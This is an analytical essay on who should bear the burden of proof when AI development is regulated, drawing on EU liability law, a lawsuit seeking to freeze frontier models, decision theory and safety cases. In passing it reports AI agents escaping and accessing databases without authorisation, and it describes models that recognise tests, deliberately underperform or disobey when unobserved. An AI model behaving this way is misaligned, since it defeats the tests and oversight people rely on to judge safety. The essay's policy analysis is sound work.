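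Suppose the homeowner with the burnt kitchen lives in Europe. Under Article 9, once she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, she can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as the heating system's logs. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets. The company can ask for evidence from her too.

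If the company fails to disclose the logs, the court presumes that the system was defective. It also presumes a defect if she shows that the system broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage, or that an obvious malfunction in normal use caused the fire. Once she has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused any damage typical of that kind of defect. A fire would probably qualify if the fault made the system overheat.

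Article 10 also covers the case in which the company hands over everything and nobody outside the company can make sense of it. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, and the claimant shows that a defect or a causal link is likely, the court must presume it. This lowers the standard of proof in countries such as Germany, where judges ordinarily have to be convinced of a fact. In an American court, a claimant who showed that a fact was likely would normally win without the presumption.

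The company can rebut all these presumptions. The directive doesn't specify how much evidence that takes, so national courts may again face the disagreement between Thayer and Morgan.

EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. The new rules cover products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December, and the 1985 directive continues to cover earlier ones. Some countries will be late. Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* on 4 December that the Austrian government had not yet put its bill before parliament.

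The directive makes it easier to win compensation, but its relevance to the pace of AI is limited. Courts apply it after somebody has suffered damage, whereas regulatory approval would require evidence before a sale. It covers death, injury, and damage to private property and data, but ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that it doesn't cover money a customer loses because of an AI agent. A manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that scientific knowledge at the time didn't allow anyone to discover the defect, although countries may restrict that defence. This defence is awkward for AI because developers often say they don't fully understand their own systems. A developer can also defend itself by proving that it never placed the system on the market or put it into service, which could matter if a model escapes during internal testing.

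A second law, the AI Liability Directive, would have filled some of the gaps. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 for claims based on fault, in which the injured person must show that somebody behaved wrongly. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault caused what the AI system did. This could have helped people with claims against a company that used an AI system carelessly, as well as against the company that made it.

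The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The idea has since come back. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, discusses the gaps with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, after AI agents caused trouble before their developers had released them. But Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that lawmakers are split over whether to revive the rules. Until they agree, people with fault-based claims have to rely on each country's ordinary rules of proof.

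### The suit to stop frontier development

On 12 November 2026, the consumer group Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. According to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026), they want a judge to bar the companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than their best one on the day of the complaint. They also want to stop AI systems from autonomously conducting or directing research into more capable systems.

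The companies can continue unless the court orders otherwise, so the nonprofits have the burden of persuasion. California's ordinary civil standard applies, so they must show that each necessary fact is more likely than not to be true.

The nonprofits must first show that they are entitled to sue the AI companies. California's Unfair Competition Law requires private plaintiffs to have lost money or property because of the practice they challenge. Their complaint about the possible end of humanity therefore also discusses their budgets. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports their claim that they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat from AI. California's highest court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023.

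Next, the plaintiffs must show that the companies are engaging in an unlawful or unfair business practice. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the complaint objects to five practices as unlawful. Two are building AI that improves itself and building AI that matches human intelligence or far exceeds it (superintelligence). The other three are deploying a system that could cause a catastrophe, one that breaks into outsiders' computers, and one that its developer could lose control of.

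Unlike hacking, which often breaks other laws, developing superintelligence doesn't obviously break any, so the nonprofits also argue that the companies' conduct is a public nuisance. In California this means a substantial and unreasonable interference with something the public shares, such as its health or its use of property. Because the nonprofits want a court order governing future conduct, they must also show that the harm is likely to continue or recur without one.

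The nonprofits' evidence gets weaker as their claims get larger. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) starts with particular incidents, including OpenAI's escaped agents in July, unauthorised access to an Australian healthcare database and a false report to the Philadelphia police. If the nonprofits can prove these, a judge might well order the companies to control their agents better. But to get all more capable systems frozen, they would also have to show that the companies can't build any such system without unlawfully endangering the public. Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, similarly finds the evidence that AI systems have got around safety controls credible but the claims about existential threats speculative.

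The complaint also quotes the companies' leaders, since American courts generally let one side use the other's own statements against it. For example, it cites Dario Amodei's estimate that there is about a 25% chance of AI's future going "really, really badly". Whether this helps the nonprofits depends on what they have to prove. If they had to show that a catastrophe is more likely than not, 25% would fall well short. But a judge who accepts the estimate could find it more likely than not that a serious danger exists, which would help if the nonprofits only have to prove that the companies are creating one. Even then, Amodei was talking about AI in general, so the judge would have to decide how much of the danger comes from each company.

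If the judge rejects the companies' first attempts to have the suit dismissed, the nonprofits could demand internal documents and test results. The public might learn more from these than from the executives' remarks, whether or not the judge grants the freeze.

No court had ruled on the complaint as of 13 November, and the companies had not yet filed responses. An earlier case suggests that a suit can have effects before anyone proves anything. In September, Florida's attorney general asked a court to stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails, according to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026). Bot Mutiny, citing Reuters, reports that OpenAI paused training its most capable models after Florida's filing and said it wouldn't resume until more safeguards were in place. The court had still not decided Florida's request.

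### Where the courtroom analogy fails

Courts are better at deciding whether an agent broke into a database last summer than at comparing two possible futures for an industry. The cause of the fire in the homeowner's kitchen may be hard to find, but the jury's decision won't change it. Whether a future AI model causes harm, however, depends partly on what the developer, its rivals and the regulators do after the decision. Courts do sometimes look ahead, as the nonprofits want the San Francisco court to do, and they can modify their orders later.

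A court also has to end the case, so it needs a rule for ties. If the homeowner loses, she generally can't sue again over the same fire, even if better evidence turns up a year later. A regulator deciding how fast AI should advance could instead let a developer train a model for three months under outside monitoring, require more tests and then decide again. If it copied the courts too closely, it might make a final decision when a temporary one would do.

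Repeated decisions have a disadvantage too, because the parties learn from them. A developer that wins with one favourable test will probably bring only one next time. And if a regulator approves each new model that is only slightly more dangerous than the last, it could end up allowing a system that it would have rejected at the start.

The largest difference is that most people affected by AI aren't in the courtroom. When a homeowner sues a company for $50,000, a mistake in either direction costs one of them about $50,000, so it makes sense to accept whichever account is more likely. A decision about the pace of AI could harm people in other countries who never used the product, or delay a treatment for patients who have never heard of the case. Compensation may not be available either. The nonprofits' complaint quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that a catastrophic AI incident could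 do more harm than the whole insurance industry may be able to cover.

Courts are also slow. Brian Schaffer had finished high school by the time the Supreme Court decided who had the burden of proof in his case. The case continued only because his parents wanted the school district to repay what they had spent on a private school. Money could make up for at least part of a mistake about Brian's schooling, but a court that took as long over a frontier model would probably rule after the developer had replaced the model several times and any harm had been done.

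## How strong the evidence must be, given the costs of error

Restricting a safe AI system and allowing a dangerous one rarely do equal harm, so a regulator needs a way to work out how probable a danger must be to justify a restriction.

Suppose the regulator must either allow or restrict a new model, which is either safe or dangerous. Let B be the loss from restricting a safe model, such as the medical research people would have done with it, and let L be the loss from allowing a dangerous one. If the probability of danger is p, restricting has an expected loss of (1 − p) × B, because it is a mistake only when the model is safe. Allowing has an expected loss of p × L. Restricting is the better choice when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × B, which rearranges to:

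p > B/(B + L)

The right-hand side is the *decision threshold*. If B and L are equal, the threshold is 50%, the "more likely than not" standard used in civil courts. If B is 1 and L is 19, it is 1/20, or 5%, so the regulator should restrict a model with a 6% chance of being dangerous even though it is probably safe. People also act on an unlikely danger when they leave a building because of a fire alarm that is probably false.

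How strong the evidence must be depends only on the ratio of the losses from the two possible errors. Louis Kaplow's *Burden of Proof* (2012) makes this point about criminal trials, where lawyers often justify a strict standard by saying that the stakes are high. High stakes also make wrongful acquittals worse, and if both losses grow by the same factor, the standard shouldn't change. An argument for restricting AI because it could kill millions of people, or for allowing it because it could cure most diseases, is therefore incomplete unless it includes the loss from the opposite error.

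L should also include only the harm the restriction would prevent. If there is a 50% chance that a rival's model would do the same damage anyway, L falls from 19 to 9.5 and the threshold rises to about 9.5%.

### How far each side has to go

Who has to bring evidence depends on both the threshold and the decider's prior. If two deciders accept the 5% threshold, one who starts with a 3% probability that the model is dangerous would allow it unless somebody gave her a reason not to, while one who starts at 20% would restrict it unless somebody reassured him.

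Odds make it easiest to calculate how much evidence each decider needs. A probability of 3% is odds of 3 to 97, and the 5% threshold is odds of 1 to 19. New evidence multiplies the odds of danger by the ratio of its probability if the model is dangerous to its probability if the model is safe. The first decider starts at odds of 3 to 97, so she needs evidence about 1.7 times as likely if the model is dangerous as if it is safe before she restricts it. The second starts at odds of 1 to 4, so he needs evidence about 4.75 times as likely if the model is safe as if it is dangerous before he allows it.

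The burden of proof is the distance between the prior and the threshold, and it can fall on either side of the debate. The table shows how the burden changes as L varies and B stays at 1.

| L | Threshold | Evidence needed to change a 3% decider's choice | Evidence needed to change a 20% decider's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 32 times likelier if dangerous | 4 times likelier if dangerous |
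| 9 | 10% | 3.6 times likelier if dangerous | 2.25 times likelier if safe |
| 19 | 5% | 1.7 times likelier if dangerous | 4.75 times likelier if safe |
| 99 | 1% | 3.1 times likelier if safe | 25 times likelier if safe |

Both deciders want critics to produce the evidence when L is 1, and both want the developer to produce it when L is 99. For values in between, they can agree on how bad each mistake would be and still disagree about who should bear the burden of proof.

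A good test would exceed these ratios, but AI tests may not be that good. Suppose dangerous models fail a test 80% of the time and safe ones fail it 5% of the time. A safe model is then 95/20, or 4.75, times as likely to pass as a dangerous one, so a pass is just enough to lower the decider's probability of danger from 20% to 5%. But if some dangerous models behave well because they recognise the test, and half of all dangerous models now pass, a safe model is only 1.9 times as likely to pass, and the decider's probability falls only to nearly 12%. Repeating the test may not help much, since a model that recognised it once will probably recognise it again.

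Nobody should count the same evidence twice. If a decision-maker's initial estimate is 20% because OpenAI's agents escaped in July, they can't then cite the escape as a reason to raise it.

### When the rule changes what people do

So far we have treated the probability of danger as a fact about the model that the regulator can only estimate. Kaplow mainly argues that a rule of proof also changes how people behave before anyone applies it. If a court requires less evidence to punish past acts, this deters more harmful acts but also "chills" harmless ones, because people avoid anything that might look like an offence. The best threshold depends on how many acts of each kind the rule prevents and how much each matters. Kaplow concludes that it could be far above or far below "more likely than not".

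If a court demands stronger evidence to protect the innocent, more innocent people may be convicted, because more people may commit crimes and the police will then open more investigations.

Licensing is simpler, because the decision directly determines what happens next. Kaplow's analysis of it comes close to the formula above. A drug that helps fewer than half of patients can still deserve approval if the benefits are dramatic and the side effects mild, and an examiner should be surer about a driver who will carry hazardous cargo than about an ordinary motorist. Kaplow adds that many real cases are mixed, because the prospect of being refused a licence affects what people do before they apply, including the research drug companies do.

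An AI licence would be a mixed case too. Suppose a developer can pay to reduce the chance that its next model is dangerous from 8% to 4%. If the regulator refuses licences when that chance is above 5%, the developer has to pay to get one. If the regulator refuses them only above 50%, the developer gets the licence either way, and the regulator has given it no reason to pay.

A low threshold can also backfire. A developer that expects a refusal might abandon a useful model, move abroad, or keep the model for its own research without releasing it. Kaplow's simple version of licensing assumes that a ban enforces itself. That is reasonable for a nuclear power station, which no utility could run secretly, but much less so for a model that a company has already trained. He concedes that recommending specific thresholds would require evidence about each setting that isn't readily available, and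 he was mostly writing about areas of law far older than AI regulation.

### The value of waiting

The formula compares allowing a model with restricting it, but a regulator can often wait and learn more. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed this choice in "Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility" (1974). People who preserve a wild valley this year can still dam it next year, but they can't get the valley back after damming it. If they expect to learn more about what the valley is worth, preserving it for now has an extra value that an ordinary comparison of expected costs and benefits leaves out.

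Suppose a model has a 4% chance of being dangerous, just below the threshold. With B at 1 and L at 19, allowing it now has an expected loss of 0.76, and banning it permanently has an expected loss of 0.96. The regulator could instead delay it for a year, with a loss of 0.1 if it is safe, and run the better of the two tests above, which catches 80% of dangerous models. Releasing the model only if it passes reduces the expected loss to about 0.29.

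Waiting helps here only because the regulator learns something. If the regulator gets no new evidence during the year and then allows the model, the expected loss is about 0.86, which is worse than allowing it at once. Anyone who proposes a pause should therefore be able to say what people will find out during it.

Delay also causes losses that nobody can undo. A patient who dies during the year can't benefit from a treatment that arrives the year after. This is a good reason not to treat delay as harmless, and the example can account for it. Waiting for the test remains the best choice until the loss from the year's delay reaches about 0.61, or roughly three-fifths of the loss from a permanent ban. Estimates of the loss from delay differ widely, and some people would put it above that.

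But Arrow and Fisher's argument is about choices that rule out later ones, and not every permanent loss does that. A year's delay may cause permanent losses, but the regulator can still release the model afterward. If a developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers training produces), nobody can recall the copies. A company that runs a model only on its own servers can usually withdraw it, so there is less to gain from waiting, although withdrawal won't undo harm already done.

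Delay can also remove choices. If a rival country used a year's delay to gain an irreversible lead, waiting would no longer be the flexible option. Some information may come only from use, in which case the regulator could learn more from a release to a few hundred vetted users than from another year of laboratory testing.

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) reports that the legal scholar John McGinnis wants to postpone regulation aimed at existential threats until regulators know more. Waiting would let lawmakers avoid a bad law that might be hard to repeal, but it would not let them undo whatever developers release in the meantime. McGinnis's argument therefore works best if the early harms can be repaired.

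### Weak and strong precaution

Environmental lawyers have argued over similar questions for decades under the name of the precautionary principle. The best-known version is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Under it, where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, governments may not use a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures to prevent environmental degradation.

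This requirement is fairly weak. It rules out waiting until the probability of harm is close to 100%, but a government could follow it with a threshold of 5% or 60%. It also leaves open who must provide the evidence. Applied to AI, it would stop the agnostic from arguing "we do not know, so carry on", but a government that compared the costs and then decided to carry on could still comply.

In 1998 a group of scientists, lawyers and activists meeting at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin, went much further. Their *Wingspread Statement* puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity rather than on the public. It applies to any threat of harm to health or the environment, even one that is neither serious nor irreversible. Although this strong version sounds radical, the Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle* points out that American law already contains some precaution,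 since Congress and the courts have sometimes allowed or required regulation based on conservative assumptions.

The statement's rule on the burden doesn't specify a standard of proof. If a developer only has to show that the chance of danger is below 5%, the rule gives the same result as the formula does for a decider who starts at 20%. If the developer has to prove that harm is impossible, the threshold is zero, which would be right only if restricting a safe model had no downside or the possible harm were infinite.

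The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the most influential objection to the strong version of the precautionary principle, which is that "it leads in no direction at all" (*Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, 2003). Every option creates some risk, including doing nothing. A hospital may miss tumours whether AI or a radiologist reads its scans, because each may miss some that the other would have found. If the hospital had to prove an option harmless before choosing it, it could neither use the AI nor go without it.

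Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, defends shifting the burden to firms, partly because it makes clear to them that they must research the risks of what they make. Kaplow thinks a rule of proof should take this kind of effect on behaviour into account. It is a good reason to demand evidence from a developer, but it doesn't help a regulator decide whether to impose a restriction that is itself risky.

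The philosopher Daniel Steel addresses that problem more directly in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015). He argues that critics have left out proportionality, which he divides into consistency and efficiency. Consistency means that the version of the principle used to justify a precaution must not also rule it out. Efficiency means that, among the precautions that pass this test, people should prefer those that work at lower cost.

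Suppose a government has a rule to restrict any activity that could cause a catastrophe through a scientifically plausible mechanism. It is considering a six-month delay to a powerful model that could cause one this way. If the delay would slow some drug research but could not plausibly cause a catastrophe itself, the rule supports the delay without also forbidding it. If outside monitoring would prevent the same catastrophe with less sacrifice, monitoring would be more efficient.

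Steel's reply works against the claim that strong precaution must *always* be paralysing, but it works less well when both sides predict a catastrophe. Someone who thinks a delay would hand a decisive military advantage to a hostile state will say that the delay fails the consistency test. The government would then have to find another precaution or adjust its rule, perhaps by requiring better evidence for the mechanism. The two sides would probably disagree about that adjustment for the same reasons they disagreed about the delay.

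Druzin and colleagues point out that Sunstein, although he criticizes the precautionary principle, accepts an "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" in *Laws of Fear* (2005). It applies to potentially catastrophic risks to which nobody can assign probabilities, and he still wants regulators to choose the least costly means. People who cite him against all precaution in AI therefore leave out part of his view.

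### Reversing the burden in international law

Druzin and colleagues argue that international law already obliges states to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. They treat precaution as a general principle of international law and combine it with the human right to life, partly because human rights tribunals can already hear complaints. They also think it would be logical to put the burden of proof on AI developers, who should understand the dangers of a product before they sell it. But they concede that this reading of the principle "has not yet received sufficient international support".

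One of their authorities is Judge Christopher Weeramantry's dissent in a case about nuclear testing (International Court of Justice, 1995). In 1995 France was about to resume underground nuclear tests in the Pacific, and New Zealand asked the court to reopen a case from 1974. The court refused by twelve votes to three because its earlier judgment had concerned atmospheric tests. Weeramantry observed that France held the actual information about the tests. New Zealand had to rely on sources such as three limited scientific visits to Mururoa atoll, one of which reported cracks in the limestone and ground that had sunk by about a metre. France replied that the tests were safe and that radioactivity on Mururoa was lower than in Paris.

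Weeramantry considered whether the court should require New Zealand to make a *prima facie* case, meaning enough evidence to establish the danger unless France answered it, or presume the danger until France proved the tests safe. He thought the second approach was well enough established for the court to use, but he based his conclusion on the first because he found that New Zealand had met its burden anyway.

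Weeramantry's dissent therefore gives less support to a complete reversal of the burden of proof than to a rule that requires developers to answer only once critics have met a burden of production. New Zealand's request was also fairly modest. It would have accepted a declaration that France must assess the environmental impact before testing, and Weeramantry noted that an assessment confirming France's claims would have defeated New Zealand's case.

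The International Court of Justice's later decisions haven't adopted the reversal of the burden of proof. In *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay* (2010), Argentina argued that a precautionary approach to a river treaty shifted the burden to Uruguay, where the mills were. The court disagreed and held that whoever asserts a fact must establish it, although the court expected the other side to provide evidence it held. In its 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the court made precaution part of a state's duty to take care. A state fails in that duty if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks", but the court's discussion of precaution didn't reverse the burden of proof.

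The opinion gives some support to people who want governments to act on early warnings about AI. But it concerns states and the environment, so applying it to AI companies would require a further argument.

Trade law limits how far governments can restrict foreign products as a precaution. Druzin and colleagues discuss a 1998 ruling on Europe's ban on hormone-treated beef, in which the World Trade Organization's appeal judges held that the precautionary principle doesn't by itself override the ordinary reading of a trade treaty. Europe lost because it had not based its ban on an adequate risk assessment. In 2006 a panel in a dispute over genetically modified crops noted that no international court had authoritatively recognised the principle as general international law.

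Governments don't have to wait for scientific consensus, however. In the hormones case and in a 2001 case about asbestos, the appeal judges accepted that a government may rely in good faith on a minority view from qualified and respected scientists. The organisation's agreement on food, animal and plant health also allows provisional restrictions when the evidence is insufficient, if the government seeks more evidence and reviews the restriction within a reasonable time. That agreement wouldn't normally cover an AI model, but it follows Arrow and Fisher's reasoning quite closely. A country that wanted to keep out a foreign model would have a stronger case with a written risk assessment, support from respected experts and a review date.

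### When the parties don't share the numbers

The two deciders with priors of 3% and 20% could have resolved their disagreement fairly easily. They agreed on B and L, and on how often safe and dangerous models pass the test, so enough test results would have brought them to the same decision. People arguing about AI often share none of these numbers. If one person thinks dangerous models will nearly always recognise a test and pass it, a pass that reassures someone else will barely affect her.

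The losses are even harder to estimate. Weeramantry wanted his court to protect the rights of people not yet born, because some radioactive products of nuclear tests have a half-life of more than 20,000 years. If L includes everyone who would have lived if humanity had not gone extinct, it becomes so large that the threshold is close to zero. A minister who counts only people alive today will get a higher threshold, and a minister who cares most about staying ahead of a rival country may count the loss of that lead as the largest part of B. No test of a model could show which of them is measuring loss correctly, and averaging their figures would hide the disagreement.

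The formula can still show when a disagreement doesn't matter. Suppose everyone involved puts the probability of danger somewhere between 8% and 40%, and thinks that allowing a dangerous model would be between 15 and 99 times as bad as restricting a safe one. Their thresholds for restriction then run from 1% to about 6%, so they should all restrict the model, without having to agree on anything else. But anyone who put the probability at 0.5% should allow it. The formula doesn't determine which probability the group should use, so the group needs a way to choose one even when its members disagree.

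## The case for making developers show safety first

If people can't agree on how likely a danger is, they could require whoever creates it to show that the activity is safe. Suppose a company wants to store explosives in a warehouse beside a school. The company chose the site, knows how it will store the explosives, and earns the rent, while the children bear the risk and gain nothing. Few people would let the company go ahead just because the parents couldn't prove that the warehouse would blow up.

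Supporters of a safety-first rule for AI think frontier developers should bear the burden of proof because they create the risk, hold most of the evidence about it, gain from going ahead, and expose people who never agreed to it. Under their rule, a developer would have to show that a system is safe enough before building or releasing it, and could not go ahead if the regulator was still unsure.

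These premises don't all support that conclusion equally well. That developers hold the evidence is a reason to make them hand it over, but this is only a burden of production. Justice O'Connor left the burden of persuasion on Brian Schaffer's parents partly because they could see the school's records. A developer's profit is a reason to check its evidence carefully, but not a reason to rule either way when the evidence is evenly balanced. Outsiders' lack of consent matters more in that case, since they will suffer if the regulator wrongly allows a dangerous model. But they would also share the benefits of a safe one, and a patient waiting for a treatment never consented to the wait. The warehouse comparison leaves out these benefits, because explosives do nothing for the school. To justify putting the burden of persuasion on developers, supporters also need to argue that wrongly allowing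 a model does much more harm than wrongly delaying one.

### From a forum post to affirmative safety

Akash (2023) argued in a forum post, *Reframing the burden of proof*, that companies should have to prove their models safe before releasing them. Outside testers had begun to examine language models for dangerous abilities, and some people thought a company should be free to release a model if the testers found nothing wrong. Akash wrote that a mistaken release could permanently destroy or disempower humanity, while too much caution would delay safe AI by a few years or decades. Tests might also never become good enough to catch a model that hid its abilities, and independent testers would have less money, expertise and access than the developers.

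Akash's example was drug approval, in which companies must test a drug and wait for the government's decision. One commenter preferred aviation as an example, because drug regulators have kept safe and effective medicines off the market. Another replied that people rarely complain that aircraft are too safe, whereas an AI regulator, like a drug regulator, would be attacked both for being too strict and for being too lax.

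In *Taking control*, Miotti turned the idea into a policy proposal for Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. He objected to "responsible scaling policies", under which a company tests its models as they grow and promises safeguards if it finds dangerous abilities. He argued that under these policies, a model is presumed safe until auditors show otherwise. He wanted governments to set two limits on the computing power used in training. Above the lower limit, a developer would have to convince a regulator that the risk of extinction was acceptably low. Above the higher limit, only an international consortium could train models. He suggested setting the higher limit at 10^24 operations, which he thought was about the amount used to train ChatGPT, so developers would have borne the burden of proof only for models smaller than the leading ones.

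In *Affirmative safety*, Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024) proposed a more exact rule, under which a developer must show that it keeps each kind of risk below a level set by a regulator, even if nobody has found clear evidence of danger. Their illustrative limits were a 1 in 100,000 chance of a major security threat from AI-enabled biological weapons and a 1 in 1,000 chance of an unexpected economic shock. They borrowed the approach from industries such as nuclear power, where American reactor designs must keep the expected frequency of core damage below once in 10,000 years.

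The formula B/(B + L) gives a threshold of 1 in 100,000 only if allowing a dangerous model would be about 100,000 times as bad as restricting a safe one. It is also very hard to show that a risk is that low. If testers run independent trials and see no failures, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3 divided by the number of trials. They would need about 300,000 trials without a failure to get below 1 in 100,000, and they can't repeat a model's release into the world that many times under independent conditions.

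A developer would have to multiply estimates instead. It might put the chance that a terrorist group tries to use the model at 1 in 10, the chance that the group gets past the safeguards at 1 in 100, and the chance that its attack then works at 1 in 100. The overall risk would then be 1 in 100,000, which is exactly the limit. If the true figure for the safeguards is 1 in 10, the risk is ten times the limit. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) also favours affirmative safety, but warns that estimates for rare catastrophes may span a very broad range. It recommends margins of safety and thresholds that are "good, not perfect".

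Wasil and colleagues don't expect tests of behaviour to be enough. Developers could also use evidence about how a model works inside and how they trained it. For example, a regulator could give a developer 100 models that behave identically in a set of tests, including some trained to disobey when nobody is watching. It could then ask the developer to identify the disobedient models by examining their internal workings. A developer might also have to show that it can protect its models from theft and respond quickly to an emergency.

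The American government briefly came close to endorsing the general idea. *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), from the NTIA, an agency in the Commerce Department, held that those who put AI systems into the world should be responsible for proving that the systems work as claimed and in a trustworthy way. A rule based on claims is weak because a company can make it easier to satisfy by claiming less.

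### How a safety case works

A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Britain formally introduced safety cases for nuclear power in 1965, and other industries adopted them later. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) outlines what such a case could look like for advanced AI.

Suppose a company wants to offer a coding agent to businesses for six months. It would first describe everything it plans to deploy, including the monitoring software and the staff who review alerts. It would then list the outcomes it must prevent, such as the agent copying itself to an outside server, and justify its assumptions about the setting, for example that customers will obey the terms of service. Finally, it would divide the deployment into parts and argue that they are unlikely to cause any of those outcomes, first individually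 and then together. An evaluator would compare the total risk over the six months with a threshold such as 0.1%.

Clymer and colleagues sort the arguments a company could use into four kinds, which they illustrate with a robber who might steal a diamond.

| Argument | Why the robber won't steal the diamond | Why the AI won't cause a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | He is an infant | It couldn't, even without restrictions |
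| Control | He is in jail | Safeguards would stop it |
| Trustworthiness | He doesn't steal | It could, but it reliably behaves as intended |
| Deference | The head of the security service vouches for the diamond's safety | A credible AI adviser vouches for its safety |

In an argument from inability, a team of experts lists ways to cause a catastrophe with the model. They design harmless tasks that anyone following those plans would have to be able to do, train the model to do them, and show that it still fails. The argument breaks down if the experts miss a plan that a criminal later thinks of, or if the model deliberately performs badly on the tasks.

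Clymer and colleagues expected developers to rely on inability first and to move down the table as their systems improved. In March 2024, existing systems seemed to them incapable of causing a catastrophe in any realistic setting. That argument became harder to make after OpenAI's agents escaped in July 2026. A company could now hardly argue that such systems are unable to escape, so it would have to show that its safeguards work or that its model won't try. Clymer and colleagues thought that showing a powerful model to be trustworthy would probably need fundamental advances in research. None of the sixteen example arguments they examined got full marks for being practical, strong and usable for very powerful systems.

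The obvious weakness of a safety case is that the company seeking approval decides what goes into it. Clymer and colleagues recommend that outside experts write a "risk case" against the system, so that the evaluator hears both sides, as a court would. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases, and that their inventors meant them to replace safety cases. These don't seem strong reasons against using both for AI, where so much depends on dangers the developer may have missed.

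### How companies use safety cases now

In February 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) began requiring a corporate body to approve a safety case before the general release of a model with certain dangerous capabilities. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) keeps this requirement. If a model hasn't reached any of the listed capability levels in Google's tests, Google deems the risk acceptable without a safety case. If a model has reached a critical level, Google writes a safety case before releasing it to outsiders and, for models that could greatly speed up AI research, before high-risk internal uses. Google doesn't need a safety case to continue development. It therefore accepts a burden of persuasion for some decisions, but its own governance function decides whether the safety case is good enough.

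Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that frontier developers make a "strong argument" for safety once their models reach certain capabilities, and suggests that third parties judge it. Anthropic won't commit to meeting these recommendations unless its competitors do too.

An outside reviewer can agree with a developer's conclusion about safety and still find the developer's evidence inadequate. In February 2026, Anthropic published a risk report on its models, and METR (2026) reviewed the section on why there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its staff. METR found that the sample was too small and the questions too coarse to reveal much, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR concluded that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate, but its own tests and the lack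 of public reports of such automation led it to agree that the risk was very low.

METR judged both whether the claim was true and whether Anthropic had supported it. Under a strict safety-first rule, a regulator with only Anthropic's report should have refused approval, even though the model was probably safe in this respect. A refusal would have given Anthropic a reason to run a better survey. It would also have delayed the model, unless the regulator could consider evidence from elsewhere, as METR did.

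Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety engineering, think AI companies have adopted the term "safety case" without enough of the method. In aerospace, an engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and tests are only part of the argument for its safety. AI safety cases mostly focus on whether a finished model misbehaves. They want safety cases to start before training, when a developer can still leave out dangerous data or choose a design easier to monitor. They also warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what everyone already believes.

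In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all fourteen people on board, although it had a safety case, a document meant to show that it was safe to fly. The official inquiry found that the people who prepared the document had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for more than thirty years. Although they had a duty to show safety, nobody made them seriously consider that the aircraft might be dangerous.

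### Drugs

American drug law is the most studied example of making companies show safety first. In 1937 a company sold a liquid antibiotic, Elixir Sulfanilamide, that contained a poisonous solvent and killed more than 100 people. No rule required the company to test the product, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize it only because "elixir" falsely implied that it contained alcohol.

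From 1938, companies had to submit evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it, but if the FDA did nothing for 60 days, they could start selling by default. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer who received the application for thalidomide in 1960, kept it off the market by repeatedly asking for more data. Worldwide, about 10,000 children were born with severe defects after their mothers took the drug, including 17 recorded in the United States.

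Congress responded in 1962 by requiring "substantial evidence" that a drug works, and by ending automatic approval when the FDA didn't object. The efficacy rule wasn't needed to stop thalidomide, which Kelsey had blocked on safety grounds, but it removed many useless drugs. The FDA reviewed 3,443 products it had allowed onto the market between 1938 and 1962, and by 1984 had found 1,051 of them ineffective.

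The rule probably also led to deaths. The economist Sam Peltzman calculated in 1973 that the number of new drugs fell from about 40 a year before the 1962 law to about 16 afterwards, and blamed the law. Critics pointed out that the fall had begun before 1962 and that other countries had seen a similar fall. In the *Cato Journal* in 1985, Dale Gieringer estimated that American regulation prevented 5,000 to 10,000 casualties per decade, while delays caused 21,000 to 120,000 deaths per decade. But he was comparing America with other countries that also regulated drugs, so his figures suggest that the FDA was too slow or too strict but don't show that companies should have been free to sell untested drugs.

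Some of the delay had little to do with the burden of proof. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees and hire more reviewers, and approvals became much faster even though companies still had to prove the same things. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the faster approvals saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, while drugs later withdrawn as unsafe caused the loss of at most 56,000. An AI regulator with too few experts could likewise do a lot of harm even under a sensible rule.

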